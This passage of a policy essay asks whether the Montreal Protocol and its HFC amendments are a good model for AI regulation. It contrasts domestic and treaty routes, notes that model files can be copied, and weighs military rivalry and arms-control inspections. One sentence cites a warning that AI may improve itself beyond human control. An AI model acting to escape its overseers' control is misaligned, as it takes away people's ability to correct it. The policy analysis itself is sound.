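The United States passed the AIM Act in 2020 and ratified Kigali in 2022. Companies that sold newer refrigerants could profit from both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the availability of alternatives, scientific consensus and financial arrangements among the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed.

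AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell if a law limits their most capable models. A country that acted alone would restrict its own companies while foreign competitors continued. The American sequence therefore seems least likely to be repeated for strict limits on training, unless other large producers accept the limits at about the same time or trade measures protect companies that comply.

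It is more realistic for testing, security and incident reports. These cost less than giving up a product, and companies that already do this work have a reason to want the same rules for their rivals. The EU and California have adopted such duties without waiting for a treaty. Britain is instead seeking international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

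The two routes differ less than they seem to. Congress passed the AIM Act four years after governments agreed the Kigali text, and it used the same percentage cuts. The international agreement was a model for the domestic law, which then made ratification easier. Britain's compact could play a similar role if its rules were specific enough for parliaments to copy.

### Where the comparison breaks down

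A tonne of refrigerant can fill only a limited number of machines, and seizing it keeps it off the market. Because an AI model is a computer file, others can copy it perfectly once someone has stolen or published it, and seizing one copy leaves the rest in use. Running a large model still takes chips, so hardware controls could slow its spread, but they could not recover the file.

AI also changes much faster than refrigeration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes this point and adds that AI involves more varied actors and more immediate competition. Six years after scientists published clear evidence of the HFC-23 gap, the parties were still asking for more analysis. An AI regime this slow would be investigating models that developers had replaced years earlier.

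Slow correction has been tolerable for HFCs because their harm builds up gradually, and even the unexplained HFC-23 emissions would add little warming by 2100. Some harms from AI may also be gradual, but others could be sudden. Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself in ways that people cannot be sure of controlling. If that happened, a finding of non-compliance five years later would be of little use.

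Military competition may be the most serious difference between AI and HFCs. The US government restricts AI chips because it believes they could add to other countries' military power. Governments had no comparable reason to hide refrigerant production or keep foreign inspectors out. A country that suspected its rival of cheating on an AI agreement might also break the agreement, whereas one country's extra HFC emissions give others no military reason to do the same.

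Arms control may therefore be a closer model for limits on the most powerful AI systems than the Montreal Protocol is. Rival states have accepted inspections of nuclear sites and weapons, and *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that whether they would accept intrusive checks on AI may depend on how dangerous they think it is.
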